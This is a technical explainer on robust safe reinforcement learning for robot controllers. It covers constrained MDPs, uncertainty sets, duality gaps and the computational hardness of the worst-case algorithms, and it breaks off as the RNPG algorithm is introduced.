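# Robust safe reinforcement learning and scalable training: guarantees against computational cost

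## What problem does robust safe reinforcement learning solve?

Robust safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to keep trained controllers, mostly for robots, within safety limits even when their training simulator is wrong. An error in the simulator can cause a controller that kept within a limit during training to break it on the real machine. Researchers therefore look for controllers that keep within the limit under every model of the world they consider plausible.

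Robust safe reinforcement learning combines two older fields. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm to the usual aim of collecting reward, and robust reinforcement learning does not assume that the training model is accurate. Together they have produced algorithms with proofs of safety, but roboticists do not commonly use them. One reason is that these algorithms usually require large changes to existing training pipelines, according to *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on moving safe controllers from simulator to robot.

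### Policies, rewards and transition models

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in some state $s$, which for a walking robot might be the positions and velocities of its body and joints. The controller picks an action $a$, such as a set of motor commands, and the system moves to a next state $s'$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In robotics it is usually a neural network. A policy may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action.

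The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Markov decision processes are named for the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Every step also yields a reward, a number that the designer chooses to express the task (metres of forward progress, say). Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, controls by how much: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$. The quality of a policy is then its expected discounted sum of rewards,

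$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the runs that can occur when $\pi$ acts in a world that follows $P$.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds up to 100. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, since it roughly measures how many steps ahead still matter. The running time of most algorithms for these problems grows with the effective horizon (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*), so problems in which distant rewards matter more are harder to solve.

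The value $J_P(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ depends on the transition model $P$, so the same policy can do well under one model and badly under another.

### A budget for harm

Safety is hard to express through reward alone. A designer could subtract points for each collision, but the right penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the best policy collides with things in order to move faster. The best policy may be to stand still if the penalty is too large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, reports that reinforcement learning without constraints achieved high returns in Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated safety tasks, but violated the benchmark's safety constraints.

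The usual remedy is to keep a separate account. Alongside the reward, each step incurs a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Let $C_P(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of these costs, with the same formula as $J_P(\pi)$ but with $c$ in place of $r$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

$$\max_\pi\; J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_P(\pi) \le d,$$

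where $d$ is the cost budget, the largest expected cumulative cost that a safe policy may incur. The designer no longer has to put a price on a collision, only to decide how much cost is tolerable.

"Safe" has a weak meaning here. The budget limits the average cost over many runs, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth satisfies a budget of 5. *Physical AI* also notes that an expected budget guarantees nothing about an individual run. Where a single failure is unacceptable, a CMDP may be the wrong formulation, and robustness to modelling errors will not fix that.

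The standard way to solve a CMDP is a primal-dual, or Lagrangian, method, which replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary ones. It holds a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, fixed for a moment and improves the policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, a task for which any ordinary algorithm will do. It then estimates the policy's cost $\hat{C}$ and updates the multiplier with a small step size $\eta$:

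$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\bigr).$$

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget, so the next policy update penalizes cost more heavily. The multiplier falls again once the cost drops below the budget.

For example, with a step size of 0.1, a budget of 5 and a measured cost of 8, a multiplier of 0.5 rises to 0.8. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer algorithm for constrained training, describes this as the violation accumulating in the multiplier over iterations. It identifies this scheme as the basis of PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. The method adds little more to ordinary training than a cost estimate and one line of arithmetic per iteration, and any robust method has to compete with that low overhead.

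### Why simulators, and what they get wrong

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and errors on a real robot can damage it or injure people nearby. In a simulator, the robot can fall thousands of times without harm. Simulators are also fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes modern simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, and credits this parallel simulation with major advances in walking, agile flight and manipulation. Training that would take hours on a physical robot can take minutes on a consumer graphics card.

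However, no simulator reproduces the world exactly. The difference between the simulator's behaviour and that of the real system is called the sim-to-real gap. Most simulators treat robot links as perfectly rigid, while real links bend and vibrate under load. They use simple friction laws for contact between surfaces to save computing time. They rarely model the battery, so they omit the drop in voltage, and therefore in motor torque, that follows a sudden acceleration. Even where the equations are right, their parameters (masses, friction coefficients, inertias) may be hard to measure and may drift as parts wear. Sensors and cameras add further errors.

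Training searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well there by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases. An optimizer is therefore more likely than chance to reach situations where the simulator is wrong, so these errors can't be treated as noise that cancels out over a long run.

A mismatch between the simulator and the real system is worse for a constraint than for a reward, because lost reward means a slower or clumsier robot, while a broken constraint means the failure that the budget was there to prevent. Let $\hat{P}$ be the simulator's transition model and $P^\star$ the real one. Training establishes that $C_{\hat{P}}(\pi) \le d$, but the engineer wants $C_{P^\star}(\pi) \le d$, which does not follow. Often, taking more risk earns more reward. The best policy in the simulator then uses its entire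 budget, so even a slight underestimate of the cost puts the real system over the limit.

Some evidence from hardware suggests that simulated safety results transfer less well than simulated performance results. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot-arm policies in four matched settings, running each policy 30 times per setting in simulation and another 30 times on a physical arm. Across the twelve combinations of policy and setting, task success rates in simulation closely tracked those on the physical arm (correlation 0.91), but safety violation rates were practically unrelated (correlation 0.09). However, twelve combinations are few, the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and software judged violations in simulation while a human operator judged them on the real arm. The policies had also learned from demonstrations rather than by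 reinforcement learning. The finding is a reason to distrust violation rates from a simulator, but it does not show how inaccurate they will be for the methods discussed here.

### Safety under every plausible model

The robust approach requires a policy to perform and stay safe under a set of transition models instead of just one. The designer takes the simulator's default as the nominal model, $P_0$, and places this uncertainty set, $\mathcal{P}$, around it. In Grand-Clément's motivating example, someone estimates transition probabilities from a limited record of past transitions and builds confidence intervals around the estimates. The uncertainty set then contains every model that fits inside the intervals, which can be narrow for transitions that occur often in the record and wide for rare ones.

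A common way to construct the set, which Chi and colleagues set out formally, is to choose a measure of distance between probability distributions and a radius. For each state and action, the set includes every next-state distribution within that radius of the nominal one. Suppose the simulator gives a robot a 10% chance of slipping when it turns on a certain patch of floor. With a radius of 0.05 in total variation distance (for two outcomes, the difference in probability), the set contains every model in which the chance of slipping there is between 5% and 15%.

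No theorem supplies the radius of the uncertainty set, so someone has to choose it by judgement. If it is too small, the real world may lie outside the set, and then a guarantee over the set doesn't apply to the robot. If it is too large, the policy gives up reward to guard against worlds that nobody expects to meet, or there may be no policy that meets the safety budget in every world in the set.

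With an uncertainty set in hand, the CMDP becomes a robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP):

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C_P(\pi) \le d.$$

Robust safe reinforcement learning evaluates a policy $\pi$ by its lowest reward and highest cost over a set of models $\mathcal{P}$. A solution keeps that highest cost at or below the budget $d$. If the real model $P^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, then $C_{P^\star}(\pi)$ is also at most $d$, so the policy stays within budget on the real system even though nobody identified the real model.

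Researchers often picture the problem as a game, as Grand-Clément does for the version without a constraint. The designer commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary then chooses whichever transition model in the set hurts that policy most. The designer wants the policy with the best worst-case value. The adversary's task of finding the worst value of one fixed policy is called robust policy evaluation.

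With a constraint, there are two worst-case searches, one for the model with the lowest reward and one for the model with the highest cost, and they may end at different models. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, count this among the main difficulties of the problem. For a delivery robot on an uncertain floor, heavy rolling resistance gives the lowest reward by slowing the robot down, while a slippery surface gives the highest cost by making it slide into furniture. The designer therefore cannot train in a single pessimistic simulator. The multiplier method also loses some of its theoretical support, because the RCMDP may lack strong duality, the property that the best multiplier problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem.

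### Averaging instead of guarding

Roboticists know perfectly well that their simulators are wrong, and they have a remedy of their own. Domain randomization means training across many simulators whose physical parameters, such as friction, mass and motor strength, come at random from a distribution that the designer chooses. If $\xi$ stands for one draw of the parameters, $\mu$ for the distribution and $P_\xi$ for the resulting transition model, the constrained version of the problem is

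$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\bigl[J_{P_\xi}(\pi)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\bigl[C_{P_\xi}(\pi)\bigr] \le d.$$

This formulation resembles the RCMDP, but it uses averages where the RCMDP has a minimum and a maximum. Averages are much easier to compute. An algorithm can estimate one by drawing some parameters, running the policy and taking the mean, and thousands of parallel environments can each run with their own draw. To find a maximum over a continuous set of models, an algorithm has to search, and the result may no longer hold once the policy changes. This difference helps explain why domain randomization has become the default tool for moving policies from simulator to robot.

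The change is just as large for safety. Suppose a policy has a cost of 4 on nine floors and 14 on a tenth, and all ten are equally likely. Its average cost is 5, which satisfies a budget of 5, but if the building's floor is the tenth one, the cost is nearly three times the budget. Including more extreme floors in the distribution raises the average somewhat, but the constraint still allows low costs on some floors to offset high costs on others. As and colleagues show that a policy can satisfy the averaged constraint and still exceed the budget on the real system.

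### A three-state example

A small example, adapted from the appendix of the same paper, illustrates these definitions. The system starts in state $s_0$, where reward and cost are both zero. It can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$, and either one moves it in a single step to $s_1$ or $s_2$, where it stays permanently. In $s_1$ every step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, as with a machine that is productive only when it runs at a risky speed. In $s_2$ both are zero. The actions differ only in how likely they are to lead to each state. In the simulator, $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.6 and $a_2$ with probability 0.5.

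Take a discount factor of 0.9. A system that lands in $s_1$ begins to incur costs one step after the start, so its total discounted cost is

$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 9.$$

The expected cost of $a_1$ in the simulator is therefore $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$, and that of $a_2$ is $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$. Reward and cost are equal at every step, so the expected rewards are also 5.4 and 4.5. If the budget is 5.4, both actions satisfy it, and $a_1$ has the higher expected reward. A CMDP solver that assumes the simulator is accurate will choose $a_1$ and use the whole budget.

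Whether $a_1$ is safe on the real system depends on a probability that may be slightly wrong in the simulator. With only three states, anyone can check the possible errors by hand. But a walking robot has a continuum of states, a neural network policy and dozens of uncertain parameters, and its developers expect training to finish within an hour. What must an algorithm compute to guarantee safety when the simulator is wrong, and can a fast training pipeline compute it?

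## Why is it hard to compute a policy that is safe under every plausible model?

When the policy only has to maximize reward, with no cost budget, the worst-case problem is hard for some uncertainty sets and manageable for others, and theorists now know fairly well which are which. Adding a cost budget removes two tools that the manageable cases depend on.

### The worst model, one state at a time

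Most reinforcement learning rests on a recursion known as the Bellman equation. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from state $s$ onwards. It equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states to which that action leads. The robust version adds one operation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Bigr].$$

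Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of plausible next-state distributions for state $s$ and action $a$. For each action, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution $p$ with the lowest expected value, and the policy takes the action with the highest worst-case value. Evaluating a fixed policy uses an average over the policy's choices instead of the maximum over actions. For a cost, the inner minimum becomes a maximum.

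Robust value iteration starts from a guess for $V$, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly computes the right-hand side of the equation at every state, using the results as the next guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 sweeps guarantee a hundredfold reduction of the error. A problem with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4,000 inner minimizations per sweep, or about 1.8 million in total. Ordinary value iteration would compute a plain average in place of each minimization.

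### What rectangularity buys

The recursion is valid only under rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary can choose each distribution independently of the others. An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it contains every combination of one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. The adversary can then minimize separately for each state-action pair, and its choices together form a worst-case model in the set. In this case, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and memoryless.

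Physical uncertainty is rarely rectangular. If a delivery robot's floor has one unknown friction coefficient, that number affects every state at once. A rectangular set still lets the adversary choose friction separately for each state, making the corners slippery and the straights sticky, which a single coefficient rules out. The guarantee still holds if the set contains every realistic model, but the policy gives up reward to protect against models that cannot occur.

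A milder assumption, $s$-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but allows links between the actions in one state. If the same patch of oil affects both a left and a right turn, the adversary can no longer pick the worst case for each turn separately. The policy can exploit this by randomizing between the turns, and sometimes must randomize to be optimal. Robust value iteration can still approximate the solution. Exact solutions are harder to compute because the optimal value may be irrational even when every number in the problem is rational, as Zhong and Ye (2026) show in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

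Without any rectangularity, evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem and note that it holds even for convex uncertainty sets. Convexity usually makes optimization easy, but here the probability of a run is a product of many transition probabilities. When one unknown parameter enters many of these factors, the policy's value can rise and fall several times as the parameter changes, so a local search may stop at a model that is not the worst.

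### Solving the inner problem

Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the time each sweep takes depends on the inner minimization, which is quick for common uncertainty sets. Take an action with three possible next states, worth 10, 6 and 0, which the simulator reaches with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected value is 7.4. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary may move 0.1 of probability, and the most harmful move is from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 6.4. In general, an algorithm sorts the next states by value and shifts probability from the highest-valued to the lowest-valued until the radius is used up.

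A similar procedure works for $L_\infty$ sets, which limit the error in each transition probability. A general-purpose linear programming solver could also handle the inner problem, but its running time grows roughly with the 3.5th power of the number of next states $n$ and depends on the precision of the numbers. Sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$, according to *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026).

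Another popular choice measures the distance from the nominal distribution $p_0$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log\bigl(p(s')/p_0(s')\bigr)$. If the set contains every distribution with a divergence of at most $\epsilon$, a standard duality argument turns the search over all these distributions into a search over one positive number $\alpha$:

$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le\epsilon}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') \;=\; \sup_{\alpha>0}\Bigl\{-\alpha \log \sum_{s'} p_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\alpha} \;-\; \alpha\epsilon\Bigr\}.$$

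The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\alpha}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so low-value states become more likely. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.1, and slipping has value 0 while staying upright has value 10. With $\alpha = 10$, the weights are 0.1 for slipping and $0.9 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.33$ for staying upright, so the worst-case probability of slipping is about 0.23. This corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.073, and the expected value drops from 9 to about 7.7.

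If the designer fixes $\alpha$ and lets the radius follow from it, the inner problem has a closed form and needs no search. Ganguly and colleagues chose the KL set for their algorithm and cite this closed-form evaluation as an advantage. The formula also uses only averages under the nominal model, so the designer doesn't have to build the other models in the set. However, a KL set of any radius excludes models that give positive probability to a transition the nominal model considers impossible. If the simulator never produces a slip in some state, no model in the set will include one, and the guarantee does not cover slipping there.

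### How far robustness alone is tractable

The time needed to find an exact solution depends on how many inner problems must be solved, as well as how long each one takes. Several papers from 2026 answer the question of how many for finite problems with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets. They analyse robust policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy under its worst model, switches every state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. The usual standard for such a method is strongly polynomial time, which means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the number of states and actions, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have.

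Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration meets this standard for $L_\infty$ sets when the discount factor is fixed. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to $L_1$ sets, which are total variation sets up to a factor of two in the radius. Zhong and Ye then tightened both bounds and added Wasserstein sets, where moving probability to a distant state uses more of the radius than moving it to a nearby one. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) showed that, for any set described by linear inequalities, robust policy iteration has at least the weaker guarantee of ordinary polynomial time at a fixed discount factor.

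In practice, the method can be much faster than its bounds. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues ran it in exact arithmetic on five benchmarks with up to 256 states. On the four standard ones, such as inventory management and a grid world, the number of iterations stayed in the low double digits. On the fifth, a chain they had designed to make the method slow, it grew in proportion to the number of states.

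Even at a fixed discount factor, the bound can contain a large constant, though. Zhong and Ye's bound depends on the number of iterations needed to permanently rule out one more bad choice, which is 29 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 528 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The main term contains the square of this number, so the bound grows more than 300-fold between the two. Suilen and Pérez show that if the discount factor is part of the input and may come arbitrarily close to 1, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games in polynomial time. These are a class of infinite games on graphs for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known, despite decades of trying.

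The shape of the set also affects how hard the computation is. If the set is an $L_2$ ball instead of an $L_1$ ball, the exact worst-case value involves sums of square roots. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding whether such a sum exceeds a given whole number, a problem computer scientists posed in 1976. This obstacle applies only to exact answers. Robust value iteration can still approximate the value to any desired accuracy, which is usually enough for engineering.

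The size of the state table is a more serious limit for robots, because all these algorithms list every state. A robot with 12 joints has $10^{24}$ states if each joint's angle and velocity are each divided into ten levels. The results also assume that the nominal model is known, and the algorithms optimize reward alone, with no cost budget. The results do show that worst-case reasoning is tractable, at least when the uncertainty set is rectangular and the problem is small.

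### Two worst models at once

In the three-state example, landing in $s_1$ brings 9 in discounted reward and 9 in discounted cost, and the budget is 5.4. Suppose the real probabilities of reaching $s_1$ may differ by up to 0.1 from the simulated ones, which are 0.6 for $a_1$ and 0.5 for $a_2$. The reward is lowest when the probability of reaching $s_1$ is lowest, but the cost is highest when that probability is highest.

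| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible probability of reaching $s_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Worst-case reward | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Worst-case cost | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Reward minus cost, one shared model | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minus cost, separate worst models | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Only $a_2$ is safe. Even a policy that occasionally chooses $a_1$ has a worst-case cost above 5.4. Requiring safety reduces the simulated reward from 5.4 to 4.5.

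The last two rows show how the multiplier method can go wrong when reward and cost have different worst models. With a multiplier of 1, the combined reward $r - \lambda c$ is zero at every step in this example, so any single model gives a total of zero. The correct total uses the worst model for each separately, which gives $4.5 - 6.3 = -1.8$ for $a_1$ and $3.6 - 5.4 = -1.8$ for $a_2$. An adversary limited to one model can never do more damage than two adversaries who choose separately, so training against a single adversary gives an estimate that is either correct or too favourable.

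Besides producing a wrong total, relying on a single adversary can lead training to choose an unsafe policy. Suppose the adversary minimizes $r - \lambda c$, and training updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the cost in that adversary's model. If the multiplier starts at 0.5, each step in $s_1$ earns a net reward of 0.5, so the adversary does the most harm by keeping the system out of $s_1$. The probability of reaching $s_1$ falls to 0.5 for $a_1$ and 0.4 for $a_2$. Training therefore favors $a_1$, whose measured cost is then 4.5. Because this cost is within the budget, the multiplier drops to zero, and training settles on $a_1$ with an apparent margin of 0.9, even though its true worst-case cost of 6.3 exceeds the budget.

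If the multiplier had started at 1.5, the adversary would have pushed the system towards $s_1$, and training would have settled on the safe action. Whether the result is safe therefore depends on the multiplier's starting value.

Using two adversaries corrects the evaluation but not the optimization. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the sum of two robust values is in general not the robust value of any combined reward. The robust Bellman equation therefore doesn't apply to the sum, and Ganguly and colleagues note that robust value iteration fails even if the right multiplier is known in advance.

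Changing the action in a state matters in proportion to how often the system visits that state, and the worst model for cost can produce different visit frequencies from the worst model for reward. Suppose a robot often reaches a junction with a risky shortcut under the worst model for cost, but seldom does under the worst model for reward. The shortcut's risk should then carry more weight than the same risk elsewhere. A recursion that stores one combined value per state doesn't include these frequencies, so it can't make the trade-off correctly.

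### Why multipliers work in ordinary constrained problems

Visit frequencies also explain why the multiplier method succeeds without model uncertainty. For a policy $\pi$ in a fixed model, define the visitation distribution

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

the discounted share of time that the system spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The expected reward is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the same formula with $c$ gives the cost. Both are linear in $d^\pi$. Moreover, the set of all visitation distributions is convex: for any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their frequencies.

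If we plot every policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical one, the points form a region without dents because of convexity and linearity. Maximizing $J - \lambda C$ amounts to sliding a line of slope $\lambda$ upwards until it touches the region for the last time. If the upper edge has no dents, some slope makes the line touch where the cost equals the budget. If the budget doesn't bind, the line touches at the best policy when its slope is zero. This property is called strong duality, and its standard proof also assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly within the budget.

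In the robust problem, each policy's frequencies are those that arise in its own worst model. Mixing two policies can change the worst model, so the mixture's frequencies need not lie between those of the original policies. Wang and colleagues prove that for some robust problems the set of these frequencies is not convex. The usual proof of strong duality then no longer works, though strong duality may still hold. It holds in the three-state example, despite the conflicting worst models, because both worst-case values change linearly as the policy shifts from one action to the other.

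### A problem in which the multiplier fails

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-state problem to settle the question. The problem can be pictured as a machine that is either working or in service. At each working step, the machine earns a reward of 1 and the policy requests service with probability $x$. A request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step in service, the machine returns to work.

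The constraint requires a minimum discounted amount of service. This is equivalent to a cost budget in which every step outside service has a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, total discounted time is 2, so a minimum of 0.1 for service is the same as a cost budget of 1.9.

Reward and constraint again have opposite worst models. Reward is lowest when requests succeed most often, because the machine then spends more time out of work, while the amount of service is lowest when they succeed least often. The worst-case reward $J$ and the worst-case amount of service $S$ are

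$$J(x) = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875\,x}, \qquad S(x) = \frac{0.125\,x}{0.5 + 0.0625\,x}.$$

A policy that never requests service has $J = 2$ and $S = 0$. One that always requests it has $J \approx 1.455$ and $S = 2/9 \approx 0.222$. The best policy that meets the minimum of 0.1 requests service with probability $x \approx 0.42$ and has a worst-case reward of about 1.727.

Eliminating $x$ gives $J = 3/(1+S) - 1$, a curve that lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The best response to any multiplier is therefore at an endpoint, never at the optimal $x \approx 0.42$. The best multiplier is about 2.45, where the two endpoints tie. It gives the multiplier problem a value of about 1.755, compared with a true optimum of 1.727, so the duality gap is about 0.027. With any smaller multiplier, the best response is never to request service, which violates the constraint. With any larger one,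 it is always to request service, which is safe but earns about 16% less than the best safe policy.

These figures use a minimum of 0.1 instead of the 1 in Ma and colleagues' example, because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. Their constrained problem therefore has no solution, although they report a gap of 21/22. They also subtract the multiplier problem's value from the true optimum, which can never give a positive gap. Their general formulas are correct for minimums up to 2/9 and reproduce the gap computed here, so their conclusion that strong duality can fail still holds.

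Randomizing once, at the start of each run, would close the gap in this example. Suppose the machine follows a policy of requesting service at every working step with probability 0.45, and otherwise follows a policy of never requesting it. The worst-case amount of service is then exactly 0.1 and the worst-case reward is 1.755, which matches the multiplier problem. In an ordinary CMDP, such a one-time mixture has no advantage, because some policy that randomizes afresh at each step has the same visit frequencies. Here, such a policy would have to match the mixture's frequencies under both worst models at once, and no value of $x$ does so. Whether strong duality holds can therefore depend on which kinds of randomization are allowed.

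The gap also shrinks quickly as the uncertainty decreases. If the success probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.003, and with no uncertainty the gap is zero. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a gap doesn't prove that every multiplier method will miss the best safe policy, since an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps might still settle near it. But the theorem that guaranteed success no longer applies, and several newer algorithms with proofs avoid the multiplier for that reason.

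## What do the methods with full guarantees compute, and how long do they take?

At least four algorithms for robust constrained problems have a claimed proof that the final policy is nearly optimal and either safe or nearly safe. All four proofs depend on conditions that few robot problems meet, and the researchers behind one of them have since withdrawn its main result.

The algorithms all treat robust policy evaluation as a subroutine, usually called an oracle, which often also returns the direction for updating the policy. The published bounds count oracle calls, or iterations with a few calls each, and leave out the computation inside the oracle.

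Below, $\underline{J}(\pi)$ is the lowest reward of policy $\pi$ over the uncertainty set, $\overline{C}(\pi)$ is its highest cost, and $d$ is the budget. The effective horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the highest possible total cost if no step costs more than 1. The requested accuracy is $\varepsilon$.

### Searching for the highest attainable reward

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, proposed an algorithm called EPIRC-PGS, which replaces the optimization with a series of yes-or-no questions. Take a target reward $y$. Does some policy earn at least $y$ in its worst model and also stay within budget in its worst model? To find out, the algorithm minimizes the larger of the reward shortfall and the budget overrun:

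$$\min_\pi \; \max\bigl\{\, y - \underline{J}(\pi),\;\; \overline{C}(\pi) - d \,\bigr\}.$$

The target is attainable if the minimum is zero or less, and too high otherwise. This reformulation is called the epigraph form of the problem. Kitamura and colleagues write the objective as a cost, which only changes signs.

In the three-state example, a policy that chooses $a_1$ with probability $q$ has a worst-case reward of $3.6 + 0.9q$ and a worst-case cost of $5.4 + 0.9q$, against a budget of 5.4. Rewards lie between 0 and 9, so the search starts at the midpoint, 4.5. For this target, the shortfall in reward is $0.9 - 0.9q$ and the cost overrun is $0.9q$. The larger of the two is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where both equal 0.45, so no policy reaches 4.5 within the budget. The next target, 2.25, is attainable by always choosing $a_2$. The search then tries 3.375 (attainable) and 3.94 (too high), and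 converges to 3.6, the best safe reward.

An inner loop answers each question by gradient descent. At every step it evaluates the reward and each cost robustly, finds the term that is currently largest, and works out how that term responds to the policy's action probabilities. For a cost, the derivative with respect to the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\, Q(s,a),$$

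where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected cost after taking $a$ there, both under the worst model for that cost. The loop takes a small step against the derivative and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. An outer loop then halves the range of possible targets.

With one constraint, 10 outer and 100 inner iterations require $2 \times 10 \times 100 = 2{,}000$ robust evaluations, plus 20 for the outer loop's own checks. Five constraints would raise the 2,000 to 6,000. Ten halvings shrink a range of 0 to 100 to a width of about 0.1.

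Kitamura and colleagues take a maximum to avoid a weakness of the multiplier method that is separate from the duality gap. The multiplier method follows the sum of a reward gradient and a weighted cost gradient, each from its own worst-case model, and these can cancel at a bad policy. They constructed a problem with two transition models in which gradient descent gets stuck this way even with the correct multiplier. For $\gamma = 0.9$, it stops at a policy that is at least 1.7 worse than the best one, in a problem where no total cost exceeds 10.

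### An error in the proof

An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective value and exceeds no budget by more than $\varepsilon$. The paper claimed that EPIRC-PGS finds such a policy after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ robust evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to an erratum now on the paper's first page, this result is incorrect.

The proof relied on the inner problem having no false minima, meaning that if no small change improves a policy, that policy is the best one. One step replaced a set of points with its convex hull, which can change the answer. In the erratum's example, $y$ is either −1 or 1, and an opponent who picks $x$ between −1 and 1 to maximize $xy$ can always reach 1. The convex hull also lets $y$ take the values in between, and choosing $y = 0$ holds the opponent to 0.

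The claim is false as well as unproven. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states, two actions and two transition models in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Every small change to the first policy makes it worse, so descent that starts there never reaches the second. Intuitively, several models can be equally bad for a policy, and reducing its cost under each can require conflicting changes. Taking a maximum instead of a sum doesn't remove this conflict.

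The same paper proves that finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular and evaluating any given policy is easy. The inner problem of EPIRC-PGS, minimizing the largest of several worst-case costs, is itself hard to approximate. For $\gamma = 0.9$, where costs can reach 10, the proof covers every $\varepsilon$ below about 0.37.

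Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard when there are several constraints. With one constraint it is easy, because robust value iteration finds the lowest worst-case cost.

Unless P = NP, then, any valid guarantee for a polynomial-time algorithm must rely on assumptions that exclude some rectangular problems. This is a worst-case result, and typical problems may be easier. In its designers' tests on randomly generated problems with five constraints, EPIRC-PGS quickly found safe policies with a good objective value in every setting, while the multiplier method failed to find a safe policy in some settings.

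### One minimization instead of a search

Ganguly and colleagues dropped the outer loop. Their algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), solves a single problem:

$$\min_\pi \; \max\bigl\{\, L(\pi)/\kappa,\;\; \overline{C}(\pi) - d \,\bigr\}.$$

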